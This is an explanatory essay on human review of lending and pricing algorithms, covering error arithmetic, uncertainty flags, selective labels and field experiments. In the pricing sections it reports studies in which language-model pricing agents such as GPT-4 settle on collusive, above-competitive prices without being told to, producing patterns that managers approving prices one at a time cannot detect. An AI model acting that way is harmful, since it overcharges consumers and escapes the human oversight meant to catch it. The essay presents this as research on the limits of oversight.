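In an invented example, a system decides 10,000 loan applications and gets 5% of them wrong. Reviewers correct 40% of the errors but also spoil 3% of the 9,500 correct decisions. They fix 200 of the system's 500 errors and add 285 new ones, so the total rises to 585, even though they are about 13 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one.

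Review breaks even when d/f = (1 − e)/e, where d is the share of errors reviewers catch, f is the share of correct decisions they spoil, and e is the software's error rate. At a 5% error rate, correct decisions outnumber errors by 19 to 1, so reviewers who spoil 3% of correct decisions would have to catch 57% of the errors. At a 1% error rate, the required ratio is 99. More accurate software can therefore make a useful review harmful even if the reviewers work exactly as before.

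Now suppose the reviewers examine only the 1,000 cases that the system rates as most uncertain, and that the system gets 25% of these wrong. With the same skill as before, they fix 100 errors and add about 23 while doing a tenth of the work, which is the argument for a referral band. The system's other 250 errors remain uncorrected because they are among the 9,000 cases that nobody examines.

The calculation assumes that reviewers do as well on hard cases as on easy ones, which is doubtful. If a credit file has too little information for the software to be confident, the reviewer may have to guess too. If she wrongly overturns more than about 13% of the correct decisions in the band, review adds errors there as well.

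Counting errors also gives a default the same weight as a wrongful refusal, which turns down an applicant who would have repaid. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs the lender R and a default costs it D. If all the reviewed cases are refusals, review saves N[edR − (1 − e)fD]. With R at €500 in lost profit and D at €5,000, reviewing 1,000 uncertain refusals would earn €50,000 from the 100 good borrowers it approves but lose about €112,500 on bad loans, even though the number of errors falls. Reviewing 1,000 uncertain approvals with the same skill would prevent €500,000 in default losses and give up about €11,000 in profit from good borrowers.

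On these invented figures, a lender interested only in profit would have people check its doubtful approvals but not its doubtful refusals. The EU's right to a review, however, mainly helps refused applicants. Including the applicant's losses can reverse the result. If a wrongful refusal also costs the applicant €2,000, perhaps because she takes a more expensive loan elsewhere, correcting the 100 wrongful refusals is worth €250,000 to the lender and applicants together. This figure doesn't include the effect of a default on a borrower.

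### Flagging a doubtful prediction or hiding it

A lender that refers uncertain cases to its staff must decide whether to show them the software's prediction. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two designs under UK law. In "selective abstention", the system withholds any prediction that is too uncertain, and the loan officer decides alone. In "selective friction", the officer always sees the prediction, with a yellow flag if it is uncertain.

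Both designs need a measure of uncertainty, and the paper uses entropy. If p is the predicted probability of default, entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 0 when p is 0% or 100% and peaks at 1 when p is 50%. With a threshold of 0.8, for instance, the system would flag or withhold every prediction between about 24% and 76%.

Withholding a prediction makes sense only if officers judge these uncertain cases better without it. The review formula shows roughly how accurate they must be. An officer who decides alone and is right in a share h of cases, whether or not the software would have been right, corrects h of the software's errors and spoils 1 − h of its correct decisions. Errors then fall by N[h − (1 − e)]. If the software is right in 75% of the uncertain cases, an officer who is right in 70% adds 50 errors per 1,000. Sargeant and colleagues similarly argue that even an uncertain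 prediction contains information, which is lost when the software abstains.

Their main objection is that applicants from groups with sparse or patchy credit records tend to receive less certain predictions, so under abstention they wait longer and depend more on which officer receives their file. The model's probabilities may also be accurate for the population as a whole but wrong for one group.

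That could be indirect discrimination, the British counterpart of disparate impact, under the Equality Act 2010, unless the lender shows that withholding is a proportionate way to reduce mistakes. Sargeant and colleagues think this would be hard to show when the lender could instead recalibrate the model, set different thresholds for different groups or use flags.

Flags can also do harm. When the model predicts with low confidence that an applicant will repay, the flag may lead the officer to refuse her. If officers refuse members of one group more often for this reason, the flags harm the people they should protect. Other officers may ignore the flag and accept whatever the software recommends. Sargeant and colleagues therefore prefer flags on legal grounds and leave open whether they improve decisions. They recommend that lenders record the uncertainty of each prediction and the officer's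 reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with it.

They also point out that the UK's new data law could encourage superficial review. If an officer's glance at a flagged prediction counts as "meaningful human involvement", a lender could use it to escape the rules on automated decisions.

### What a limit on speed buys

A limit on how fast a price can change gives staff time to review the change. Suppose an item costs a shop 30 and sells for 50, and a faulty forecast pushes the price towards 20. Without a limit, the shop loses 10 on every sale from the first day. With a limit of 20% a week, the price falls to 40, then 32, then 25.60. Only the third cut takes it below cost, so staff have two weeks from the first cut to find the error before the shop sells at a loss. The shop still earns 10 less per item in the first week and 18 less in the second.

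How much those two weeks help depends on the monitoring. If staff have a 50% chance of noticing the error in any given week, they have a 75% chance of catching it in time. A 10% limit keeps the price above cost for four weeks, which raises the chance to 94%. If nobody is checking, either limit only delays the loss.

The same limit delays a correct markdown. If the item is a winter coat in March and the right price is 20, the shop reaches it only with the fifth weekly cut under the 20% limit and the ninth under the 10% limit. A shop can shorten this delay by letting a manager approve a larger cut, so that the limit prompts a review instead of blocking the change.

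Much larger pricing errors have happened. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe a textbook that reached $23 million because software set its price by tracking competitors. They also describe thousands of products that went on sale for £0.01, costing many small sellers up to £100,000. A floor at cost price would have stopped the penny sales immediately. A $100 textbook whose price rose by 20% a week would take 68 weeks to reach $23 million.

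### Refused applicants and the missing half of the record

A lender has to know which decisions were wrong to use the review formula, but it learns this only for the loans it grants. This gap affects nearly every measure of oversight in lending.

Suppose a reviewer examines 1,000 refusals and reverses 60 of them. Of these 60 borrowers, 54 repay and 6 default. Her record looks excellent, but the lender's files can't show how many of the 940 applicants whose refusals she upheld would have repaid. If 46 would have, she caught 54 of 100 wrongful refusals, or 54%. If 446 would have, she caught 54 of 500, or about 11%.

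The gap also encourages caution, because a reviewer's mistake becomes visible only when an approved applicant defaults. Nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so a reviewer who never reverses a refusal has no mistakes on record.

The software's accuracy figures have the same weakness if they cover only approved borrowers, and so does any comparison of wrongful refusals between ethnic groups. Retraining may not help either. If a model wrongly rates seasonal workers as bad risks and the lender refuses them all, the lender will get no new repayment data from them that could correct the error.

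A lender can estimate how many refused applicants would have repaid by approving a random sample of them. If it lent to 200 of the 940 and 120 repaid, it could estimate that about 564 of the 940 would have repaid, and that the reviewer had caught only about 9% of the wrongful refusals. The other 80 borrowers in the sample would have defaulted. Checking how refused applicants fared with other lenders is cheaper, but it misses everyone who found no loan, and the other loans may have had different terms.

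### Overrides that change what the software learns

Shops have a milder version of this problem because they observe sales only at the price they charged. Some pricing software therefore experiments, often with a multi-armed bandit, a method that tries several prices and gradually favours those that earn the most. A manager who overrides one of these prices also alters the experiment.

*Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (2026) addresses whether the software's decision or the manager's produced the result when the manager overrides a recommended price. Suppose the software recommends €120 a night for a holiday flat, the manager changes this to €90, and a guest books. If the software records the booking as a success for €120, it will overestimate demand at that price. It has to at least store the price the guest was offered.

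Overrides can improve the software if the records are correct. Chen, Cohen, Miao and Wang study a model in which a system recommends prices and a manager accepts or replaces them. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a summary by the consultancy where Cohen works, reports that the combination can earn more than either the software or the manager alone. The manager's judgment must differ enough from the software's to add information, but not be so biased that it cancels the benefit. For example, the software learns nothing from a manager who always agrees with it, and it gets no evidence about normal prices if the manager cuts every price by half.

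In the model, early overrides help by improving what the software learns, while later ones are most valuable when they correct its mistakes. The review formula leaves out the learning benefit because it counts every spoiled decision as a loss. An override that loses money this week may still earn it back by showing how many people buy at a price the software had not tried. Similarly, a loan officer who approves an applicant below the cutoff creates a repayment record that the bank would otherwise lack.

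### Approval ratios, and why deleting a column does not equalise them

A lender can count its approvals without knowing who would have repaid. Suppose it approves 600 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women. The women's approval rate divided by the men's is 45% / 60%, or 0.75. US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and analysts often use the same threshold for lending.

The ratio can reveal a pattern in human review that a reviewer who reads one application at a time cannot notice. If reviewers reverse 40 refusals of men and 10 of women, the ratio falls to 0.72, even though each reversal may be well founded. But the ratio does not show whether the refusals were mistaken, and a lender could even raise it by refusing more men who are creditworthy.

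The legal scholar Talia Gillis argues in *The Input Fallacy* (2022) that banning sex or ethnicity as an input does not work for modern credit models. She used mortgage data to simulate lenders that price loans by algorithm, and found that disparities remained after she removed the protected characteristic.

Removing a characteristic from a model's data may not prevent unequal results between groups. Other data, such as postcodes, can reveal the characteristic, though sometimes only when many weak clues are combined. Groups also often differ in income, savings and length of credit history, partly because of past discrimination. A model that uses those facts will produce unequal results even if it doesn't infer who belongs to which group.

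Removing a protected characteristic from a credit model can also make its decisions less fair. Suppose a gap in employment predicts default for men but mostly reflects childcare for women. A model that includes sex can account for this difference, while one that excludes it may penalise men and women alike for the gap. Gillis concludes that regulators should test the outcomes of credit models instead of policing their inputs. The two approaches can conflict because a lender has to use an applicant's sex to correct for the childcare gap, and a ban on that input prevents the correction.

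### Prices that look right one at a time

Pricing software can produce a harmful pattern even when each price looks reasonable on its own. In the best-known demonstration, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) put two simulated firms in a market and gave each a program based on Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error.

The program keeps a table with an estimated long-run value for every price it could charge after every combination of the two firms' last prices. After each round it updates one entry:

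new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit now + δ × best value available next).

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight on future profits. The program usually picks the price with the highest value, but sometimes picks one at random to gather information.

The programs typically settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly price and well above the competitive one, although they had no instructions to cooperate and could not communicate. The monopoly price is what one owner of both firms would charge. At the competitive price, neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its own price. When Calvano and colleagues forced one firm to undercut the other, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the old level. The researchers interpreted this as punishment that keeps the firms from competing.

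In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) replaced the Q-learning programs with OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Each firm's model received the prices from up to 100 previous rounds, the firm's sales and profits, and notes the model had written earlier. The researchers instructed it to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. Prices exceeded the competitive level in runs of only 300 rounds.

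Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices. One version repeated that the model should not undermine profitability, while the other mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Both led to high prices, but prices were much higher under the first, and profits were close to those of a monopoly.

The researchers then rewound some runs and replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This led the model to set higher prices, which is evidence that such reasoning contributed to the outcome. Fish and colleagues report that their results also hold with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

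A manager who approves these prices one by one would see no error from the firm's point of view, because each price exceeds the cost, resembles the competitor's and brings in a good profit. To recognise the problem, she would have to estimate what prices competition would have produced, which requires knowing both firms' costs and demand and how each firm reacts to the other. A price ceiling would not help, because a firm has no reason to set one below a price that earns it more money. Competition authorities do have a reason to look for the pattern, but Calvano and colleagues point out that antitrust policy typically targets explicit agreements, and these programs never make one.

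### How realistic the simulated markets are

The first objection to these simulations is that the programs learn too slowly. Those in Calvano and colleagues' study needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning. At one price change a day, 300,000 rounds would take more than 800 years, although Calvano and colleagues note that prices started to rise much earlier. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) adds that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing. The experiments with language models partly answer the objection about time, because these models are already trained.

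Other learning methods often lead to competition. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven standard methods against one another and themselves in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. After ten million rounds, prices in 25 of the 28 pairings had reached the competitive range. One method, UCB, kept prices near the ceiling when it played against itself. High prices are unusually hard to sustain in such a market, so the result may not apply to shops whose customers have favourite brands.

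Real competitors also differ, while many simulations use identical programs. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers, using the open-source model DeepSeek-R1. They called a model patient if they instructed it to seek profit over a long horizon.

| Sellers in Keppo and colleagues' simulated market | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
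| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted model | 10% |
| Two models, one with less market data | 7% |
| A patient model and a Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Most differences between sellers lowered prices, but a difference in model size had little effect because the smaller model followed the larger one's pricing. The result for three sellers also suggests that adding one competitor may not solve the problem. Fish and colleagues are less optimistic that differences between sellers help, and report that high prices persisted in their experiments when the firms used different pricing agents. The German fuel margins discussed later provide evidence from a real market.

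Researchers also disagree about why the prices stay high. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced Calvano and colleagues' market with 1,024 pairs of programs. The average price was about two thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, and the rival again cut its price after a forced undercut. But it usually also cut its price after a forced price increase, which is hard to explain as punishment for undercutting.

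Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then calculated the most profitable way for each program to depart from its usual prices while its partner's strategy stayed fixed. Departing this way raised profits by 17.5% on average. The programs kept prices high because they had never found this more profitable strategy, not because the threat of punishment deterred them. When the researchers paired programs from different training runs and switched off learning, the price premium fell by 80%.

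This suggests that replacing one firm's software could break the pattern, at least for a while. When Calvano and colleagues swapped partners among their own pairs of algorithms but let the algorithms keep learning, the extra profits collapsed and then partly recovered.

Theorists have found several other routes to high prices. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which firms using Q-learning keep prices high, and a minimum probability that such prices emerge. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) argues that threats are unnecessary, because a firm that deploys an algorithm commits itself to a way of reacting, which a rival can take into account when setting its own prices. A regulator that looked only for punishment of price cuts would miss such cases.

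How a firm connects a language model to its market may matter as much as the model itself. In experiments by Bichler and colleagues, competing models could keep prices high when they set a new price every round using the full price history, including the rival's prices. Models moved towards competitive prices when they worked from summaries of their own profits and updated a range of possible prices only every 25 or 50 rounds.

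When the two kinds competed, one sometimes kept its price high while the other repeatedly undercut it slightly, and both stayed above cost. An auditor who read only the instructions and checked which model the firm used could miss the difference. She would also need to know what market data the model receives, how much of the past it can use and how often it changes the price.

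## Controlled experiments with people who review or use algorithms

Lenders can rarely tell how good their reviewers are, because they don't learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Researchers can avoid this problem in an experiment by recording what every applicant does with a loan before reviewers decide whom to approve.

### Bankers and recruiters choosing between two applicants

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The experiment tested whether human oversight, which Article 14 of the AI Act requires, prevents discrimination.

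The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. As borrowers, they learned that a loan of 100 points would grow to 300, and they chose how much of the 300 to pay back. As workers, they added up as many sets of four small numbers as they could in five minutes. On average, they paid back 108 points and solved 61 sums.

The researchers then trained software to predict which applicants would be in the top 30%. The "generic" models used age, education, income, a score for motivation and self-confidence, gender and nationality, while the "fair" models left out the last two. In lending, the generic model classified 91.7% of applicants correctly and the fair model 84.5%. The figures for hiring were almost the same. A model that placed nobody in the top group would have classified about 70% correctly.

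"Fair" here means only that the researchers excluded gender and nationality as inputs. They had first tried to correct the training data for both biases, but could not get satisfactory results for the two at once. As Gillis's mortgage simulations showed, excluding a characteristic does not guarantee equal outcomes.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 bank and personnel professionals in the two countries each chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third decided without software, a third saw the fair model's grades, and a third saw the generic model's grades. The researchers told the last group that relying on the grades might lead them to discriminate.

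Participants' pay depended on their choices. A banker received the amount that one of her chosen borrowers repaid. A recruiter received four points for each sum that one of her chosen workers had solved, minus a wage of 100 points. Each 100 points was worth €4.30, and average earnings were €4.40 for bankers and €6.00 for recruiters.

Even when one applicant's grade was two levels higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair model no more often than the generic one.

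| Outcome in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment | No software | Fair model | Generic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between men and women | Favoured women | No clear bias | Favoured men |
| Choices between Germans and Italians | Favoured Germans | Favoured Germans | Favoured Germans |
| Points repaid to bankers per 100 lent | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points repaid if bankers had followed the model | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
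| Sums solved by the workers whom recruiters chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums solved if recruiters had followed the model | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Participants without software did no better than picking applicants at random, and access to a model did not improve their results. Those with access would have earned more by following the model. But the models were trained on the same 528 applicants, so their advantage might be smaller with new applicants.

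The advice still affected whom participants chose. Participants who decided alone favoured women, and the fair model removed that bias. The generic model, which was strongly biased towards men, led participants to favour men instead. Its bias towards Germans also led them to discriminate against Italians. The fair model did not reduce the nationality bias, perhaps because many participants preferred applicants from their own country and were free to act on that preference.

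In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Participants overrode the fair model to favour the kind of applicant they preferred, and they followed the generic model more often when it shared their preferences. The Commission's own summary, the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), emphasises that people were equally likely to follow either model. Participants rarely followed either one, so this finding does not indicate blind trust.

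Some participants may have rejected the generic model's advice on principle, because they knew it discriminated. They would have lost money but exercised the kind of oversight the AI Act is meant to encourage. Principle can't explain much of the result, though, since participants rejected the fair model just as often.

The researchers also tested whether fair software could help a prejudiced person discriminate more precisely. Suppose a woman would produce work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6, and a recruiter hires the man unless the woman is better by at least 2. With perfect software, he sees the gap of 1 and hires the man. Without it, he might misjudge them as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. But in the experiment, participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with software as without it.

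### What the bankers could not do

Real lending differs from this task in ways that could make reviewers look worse or better. Most importantly, the researchers gave the models only the characteristics that participants also saw, so bankers had no information about an applicant that the software lacked. They could not, for example, call the man with the severance payment to ask why his income had stopped. Loan officers at work, whom the next section covers, can often ask applicants such questions.

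Participants also had little reason to try hard. A banker who ignored the generic model lost about 10 points on average, or 43 cents. Nobody would audit her decision, and no applicant would complain about it. The experiment can't show whether the threat of an audit would make a bank employee more careful or make her follow the software to protect herself. Participants also had to choose one of the two applicants, while a real lender can refuse both.

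In interviews after the experiment, 13 participants said they judged individual circumstances and "soft" qualities better than software could. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. When fairness conflicted with their employer's interests, they generally put the employer first. This is a problem for any law that relies on a bank's own staff to protect applicants from the bank's software.

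EDPS (2025), guidance from the EU's data protection supervisor, defines human oversight as meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the system's decisions. By that standard, the professionals' oversight failed on performance with both models. They had the authority to reject every recommendation, so authority alone does not guarantee meaningful oversight.

### What a refused applicant can spot

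An applicant also reviews the lender's decision when she considers whether to contest it. She needs an explanation that lets her recognise a mistake, and what it must include depends on the type of mistake.

*Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) describes an experiment by the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator. The regulator planned for 8,860 participants, enough to detect a difference of five percentage points between explanations. Each participant judged whether a credit card company had made the correct decision on each of five applications. Two decisions, an acceptance and a refusal, were correct. The other three each contained a different error: wrong data, too much reliance on one fact, or failure to consider a relevant fact.

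The company's message explained the decision in one of four ways:

- a table of the data held about the applicant, with averages for past applicants and the source of each figure;
- a shorter table of the facts the algorithm had considered, with their importance and whether each helped or hurt the application;
- a combination of the two, limited to the facts considered;
- the same combination with the decision rule, such as accepting applicants who had no recent debt collections or late payments.

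The correctly refused applicant had four debt collection accounts from the past two years, compared with an average of 0.10. She was using 96% of her credit limit and earned about half as much as the average applicant. The first table showed all of this, with a warning that the algorithm did not always consider everything listed. The second showed only the debt collection accounts, marked as the most important information.

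Readers of the first table could notice a wrong income figure but could not tell whether it had affected the decision. Readers of the second could see that the decision relied on a single fact, but they would have to think of any missing relevant facts themselves. In a pre-test with simpler information, participants judged 87.5% of decisions correctly. For the more complicated main experiment, the researchers cautiously assumed 50% when they calculated how many participants they needed.

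All four messages told the applicant that the company would reconsider only if she gave a "valid, appropriate reason", so an explanation that hides the error can also prevent the human review. Unlike the participants, who had to judge a stranger's profile, a real applicant has the advantage of knowing her own income and debts.

### A veto over an algorithm that keeps prices high

In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) tested what people do when they can use a program that has learned to keep prices high, like those in the simulations described earlier. In laboratories in Düsseldorf and Potsdam, 300 participants each played a firm with one competitor.

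The firms had no costs and chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated customers, who would pay at most 4, bought from the cheaper firm or split evenly between the two if the prices were equal. If both firms charged 4, each earned 120 points per round. If one cut its price to 3, it earned 180 and the other earned nothing. Prices of 2 or less counted as competitive.

The program had learned its strategy in advance through Q-learning. It charged 4 as long as both firms did. If the competitor charged anything else, the program cut its price to 1 and went back to 4 only after both firms had charged 1 in the same round. Undercutting the program earned a firm less than matching it: cutting to 3 and then charging 1 earned 180 + 30 = 210 points over two rounds, while staying at 4 earned 240. Participants practised against the program, and those who could use it also saw how much it had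 earned in an earlier experiment.

One hundred participants always set their own prices. Another hundred could let the program set their prices for a whole game. The last hundred could receive its advice and override it in any round. Everyone played five games, and after each round the game had a 95% chance of continuing.

People who kept a veto took the program's advice in about 82% of cases, compared with about 53% for those who had to give up control. Both groups used the program less as the five games went on.

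| Average market price in Normann and colleagues' experiment | First game | Fifth game |
|---|---|---|
| No program available | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Program available, with no veto | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| Program's advice available, with a veto | 2.09 | 2.22 |

By the fifth game, prices were highest among the people who had no program, who had gradually learned to keep them high on their own. The researchers had expected the opposite, because two firms that both used the program without a veto always charged the monopoly price of 4.

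Without a veto, much of the fall in prices came from participants who declined the program and faced a competitor who used it. In about a third of these pairings, they repeatedly undercut the program and then charged 1 to end its punishment. They earned less than they would have by cooperating, but the competitor did much worse, averaging 21 points per round instead of about 90. Normann and colleagues suggest that these players cared more about beating their opponents than about earning money. Some of these competitors then stopped using the program.

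Participants with a veto often rejected the program's advice, whether it recommended a high price or a low one. When it recommended 4, between 21% and 50% of them chose another price, depending on the game, and these changes lowered the price by 2.21 on average. When it recommended 1 as a punishment, between 32% and 43% charged more. Charging more prolonged the punishment, because the program would not recommend 4 again until both firms had charged 1. In one market, the program recommended 1 for 21 rounds in a row.

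The veto benefited the simulated customers, but the participants were not trying to protect them, and the overrides reduced the firms' profits. Each firm earned about 69 points per round when both took the overridable advice, compared with 120 when both had handed over control. A real company could train its managers to follow the program or pay them for higher profits, and customers would then lose the benefit even though the managers still had a veto.

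The market was also very simple, with two firms, six possible prices and a program that did not learn during play. Real managers have years to learn that accepting high prices is profitable, although their costs and customers also change. The experiment is good evidence that a colluding algorithm does not necessarily raise prices whenever firms can use it. It is much weaker evidence that human vetoes protect consumers. To rely on vetoes for that, a competition authority would need evidence that managers keep overriding the algorithm after they have learned how much profit they lose by doing so.

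### When people and software do better together

The bankers' poor results were not unusual. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 that compared people, software and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains.

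Performance also depended on relative skill. The combination tended to beat both people and software alone when people were the better of the two, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the software was better, which is consistent with the review formula.

The software in those experiments is now several generations old, so the average may not hold for today's systems. The later experiments still partly fit the pattern. Gaudeul and colleagues' bankers were worse than their software and had no extra information, and their involvement lowered the returns. The pricing experiment is harder to place because the participants' overrides reduced profits but helped customers, so whether the combination performed well depends on whose interests the researcher measures.

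A lender also can't tell from these averages whether to have its staff review every case. A reviewer might add nothing on ordinary applications but prevent mistakes on the few where the software lacks an important fact. An experiment that gives the person and the software identical information leaves out those cases.

### Ben Green's objection and a trial in child protection

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 policies and argues that people cannot reliably do the oversight these policies require. An oversight rule can therefore be harmful as well as ineffective. It reassures the public that someone will catch the mistakes, which makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty system. When the system fails, the agency can blame the employee who was supposed to supervise it.

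Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The plan would then go to public review. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* makes a related argument about EU law, that oversight may even worsen the effects on the people concerned unless the effectiveness of human control is continuously assessed.

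The pricing experiment is one reason to take the worry about reassurance seriously. Participants were far more willing to use the program when they had a veto, even though pairs of users earned less with the veto than without it. People may accept a system because they can overrule it, whether or not they overrule it well.

A field experiment partly answers Green. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) studied child protection teams of about five social workers who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate in a Colorado county. For 17 months, the researchers randomized by household whether the team could see an algorithm's risk score. The trial covered 4,681 children.

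The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. It relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud. So, unlike the bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the workers had information that the software lacked.

Access to the score reduced an index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, though that result was less certain (p = 0.068). Teams with the score investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who stayed healthier. They did this without investigating more families overall or simply picking the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that with the score they no longer had to search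 through a family's history and could concentrate on what had changed.

The results on disparities are promising but much less certain. Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children had worse hospital outcomes than other children. The estimated gaps shrank by 50% to 80% when teams had the score, but these reductions were not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result, which Grimon and Mills now attribute to an error in a statistical software command.

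Without the score, teams in the trial investigated Black children with below-median risk at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other children with similar scores. With the score, the rates were comparable. However, only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 members.

The trial is evidence against the broad claim that people cannot use an algorithm's advice well. It is weaker evidence that they can supervise an algorithm that would otherwise decide by itself, because no group of families had their cases decided by software alone. Such a group would have been legally and practically impossible, so Grimon and Mills estimated how the algorithm would have done on its own. They concluded that teams with the score probably did better.

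A lender could not assume that giving one underwriter a score and a few minutes per file would bring the same benefit. The social workers discussed each case as a group, knew what information the score used and had been trained with examples of when it could mislead. The county also tested how the arrangement affected children's health instead of relying on the workers' formal power to disagree with the score. Green asks agencies to do something close to this before they adopt such a system.

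## Field experiments on human discretion in lending

A bank's own records tend to make its underwriters look worse than they are. If software approves the easy applications and staff decide the doubtful ones, the staff's borrowers will default more often than the software's, even if the staff choose well. Comparing banks has a similar problem, because a bank that gives its underwriters more discretion may also train them better or serve different customers.

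A lender can remove these differences by randomly assigning each application to software or to an underwriter. Both will then receive about the same mix of incomes, debts and character traits, including traits that nobody recorded. Any later gap in results larger than chance could produce comes from who made the decision.

However, random assignment covers applications, while profits and defaults can be observed only for loans that are made, so how refused applicants would have performed remains unknown. The result also depends on the change being tested. Evidence about replacing underwriters with software may not apply to letting underwriters correct the software.

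### Car loans decided by software or by underwriters

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States, which acquires its loans from more than 4,000 dealerships. Lenders bid for these customers, so a lower interest rate makes an offer more likely to win. In 2013 the firm introduced software that could decide an application without an underwriter. Each application had an equal chance of going to the software or an underwriter. About two million applications from 40 states led to about 140,000 loans.

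The underwriters' loans had a profitability of 26.4%, and the software's loans were 2.7 percentage points (10.2%) more profitable. The software's borrowers also defaulted less often, by 1.6 percentage points (6.8%), which implies default rates of roughly 22% for the software and 24% for the underwriters. When a borrower defaulted, the lender recovered slightly more from selling the car if the software had approved the loan.

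The 10.2% is profit per loan, not per application. If the underwriters made 100 loans, the software would need to make at least 91 of the same size to match their total profit.

The software's lead grew with the complexity of the loan, which Jansen and colleagues measured by how far off a forecast of default was likely to be. The lead was 4.1 percentage points among the quarter of borrowers with the lowest credit scores and 1.9 among the quarter with the highest. In the version published in *Management Science*, also called *Rise of the Machines*, underwriters and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The underwriters' results got worse as loans became riskier and more complex, while the software's stayed relatively stable.

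Underwriters also had a reason to make loans that were bad for their employer. According to Indarte's (2021) comments on the study, they earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. They therefore gained immediately from winning a customer, while the cost of a default came later and fell mostly on the lender.

Underwriters responded to the lender's guardrails by keeping loans just within them. For example, if a high-risk borrower wanted more than 125% of the car's value, the loan required an exception and a higher interest rate. For a car worth $10,000, the limit was $12,500, so an underwriter who wanted to win a risky customer could offer $12,400 at a competitive rate.

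The loans just below the limit suggest that underwriters did this. In that range, the underwriters' borrowers had lower credit scores, more debt relative to income and more past bankruptcies than the software's borrowers. Underwriters generally charged less than the software, and their discount was 0.27 percentage points larger just below the limit than just above it. After three years, the default rate on loans just below the limit was 8 percentage points, or 38%, lower for the software than for the underwriters. The software's loans there were also more profitable by 7.5 percentage points, almost three times the overall difference.

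Indarte questioned whether the results for complex loans show that people are worse at analysing them. Complex loans may instead be easier to manipulate, in which case the underwriters' pay could explain both findings. A lender might then narrow the gap by changing how it pays its staff, without replacing them. Indarte also wanted data on refused applicants, to check that the software and the underwriters had received similar applications.

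### What the software's higher rates mean for borrowers

The software's loans carried interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher on average. The difference was still 0.29 points after Jansen and colleagues controlled for borrower, car and loan characteristics, so the software charged similar customers more. On a hypothetical $15,000 loan over five years at 18%, an extra 0.44 points costs about $3.60 a month, or $216 in total.

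Avoiding default also helps borrowers, who can lose the car if they default. About 16 fewer borrowers per 1,000 defaulted when the software decided. But this may be partly because the software refused applicants whom an underwriter would have accepted. Some of those applicants may have avoided a debt they could not repay, while others may have been denied a loan they would have repaid.

The underwriters' cheaper loans did not always help borrowers either. Just below the 125% limit, where the underwriters' discounts were largest, about 21% of their borrowers defaulted within three years. A low rate helps customers who can afford the loan, but it may persuade others to borrow too much.

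The trial is therefore strong evidence that the software raised this lender's profit per loan. It doesn't show whether customers as a whole were better off, because that also depends on what happened to the people who left without a loan.

### A slider for suppliers who sell on credit

A supplier that lets business customers pay later is also a lender. It usually charges no interest, so its main decision is how much each customer may owe. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested the effects of giving suppliers more freedom to adjust the credit limits that software recommends.

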